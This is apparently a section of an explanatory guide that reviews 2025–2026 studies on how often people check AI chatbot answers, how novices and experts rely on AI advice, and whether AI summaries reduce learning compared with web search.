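*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot that gave each person three right and three wrong answers. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Using more AI sources besides the chatbot predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web search didn't.

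This result is weak evidence for asking a second model instead of searching. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. Someone who searched was therefore likely to find the same wrong answer. The participants also chose what to consult, so those who asked another AI may have been better at such tasks anyway. Checking a registry or publisher's record avoids conflicting web pages, but these records answer far fewer questions.

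### How often people check

People rarely open the sources an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to those pages, and on an ordinary result in 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

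Many searches aren't worth checking, so the 1 percent figure doesn't mean that people were careless the other 99 percent of the time. The researchers also counted only the first three cited sources, and they collected the search pages in April, so some people may have seen different summaries. But these errors would have to be very large to hide a high rate of checking.

People don't check much even when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12 percent. The students were satisfied with most of the systems, usually rating them above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and the students may have felt they already knew enough about subjects such as why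 leaves change colour.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links from the chatbot's answers made up only 1 percent of the non-AI pages that people opened. Some participants checked nearly everything and others never checked. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. A friendly chatbot also made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. The employee should therefore decide what to check before reading the answer, based on how much harm an error would do, instead of waiting until something looks wrong.

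Telling people to check may help if they also have a way to do it. Ma and colleagues told 96 vocational students to verify their answers and gave them an AI, a search engine or both. Those with only the AI finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but they made fewer attempts to compare sources. In the group with both, 78.1 percent tried to cross-check, and the group did best on a similar follow-up task. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI-only group, who had no search engine to check with. The students also kept their tools for the follow-up task, so the result doesn't show how much they had learned.

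### Novices and experts

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged whether tutors' responses were correct, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The novices followed the AI more closely, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. The experts sometimes rejected good advice. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. When the AI explained its reasoning, people were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

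A newcomer who judges a model's answers by how sensible they sound will probably do no better than the model, but looking up a package on PyPI takes no expertise. An employee who knows nothing about record linkage can still see that a package has no project site, or that Crossref lists a different co-author for a paper than the model did.

Experts don't always do these simple checks either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, the scholars who missed wrong citation details still tested the system in other ways, such as checking whether it had drawn on a paper's text or its figures. The researchers suggest that the scholars didn't know models often get citation details wrong, and that checking them was a burden in a short session. A beginner with a checklist could do better at checking citation details.

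### What people learn from a summary

Opening the sources may also help people learn more. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. In most of them, people used either a language model or ordinary Google results to learn about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend.

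Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the people who used a model felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and it contained fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 readers in one experiment found the model users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, without knowing which tool the writers had used.

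The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, and when one group used ordinary Google results and the other used Google's AI summaries. Melumad and Yun therefore think that people learn from the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary does for them. In another experiment, the model gave live web links alongside its summary. People still learned less than those who used Google, because they had little interest in the sources after getting the summary.

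These results may not fully apply to someone with a real problem to solve. PsyPost points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was, and that people with a personal stake in the outcome may behave differently. The comparison also suits web search unusually well, because anyone who wants to grow vegetables already knows what to type. The charity's employee didn't know what to type until a model supplied the term "record linkage". Now they can read the survey article themselves instead of asking the model to summarise it.
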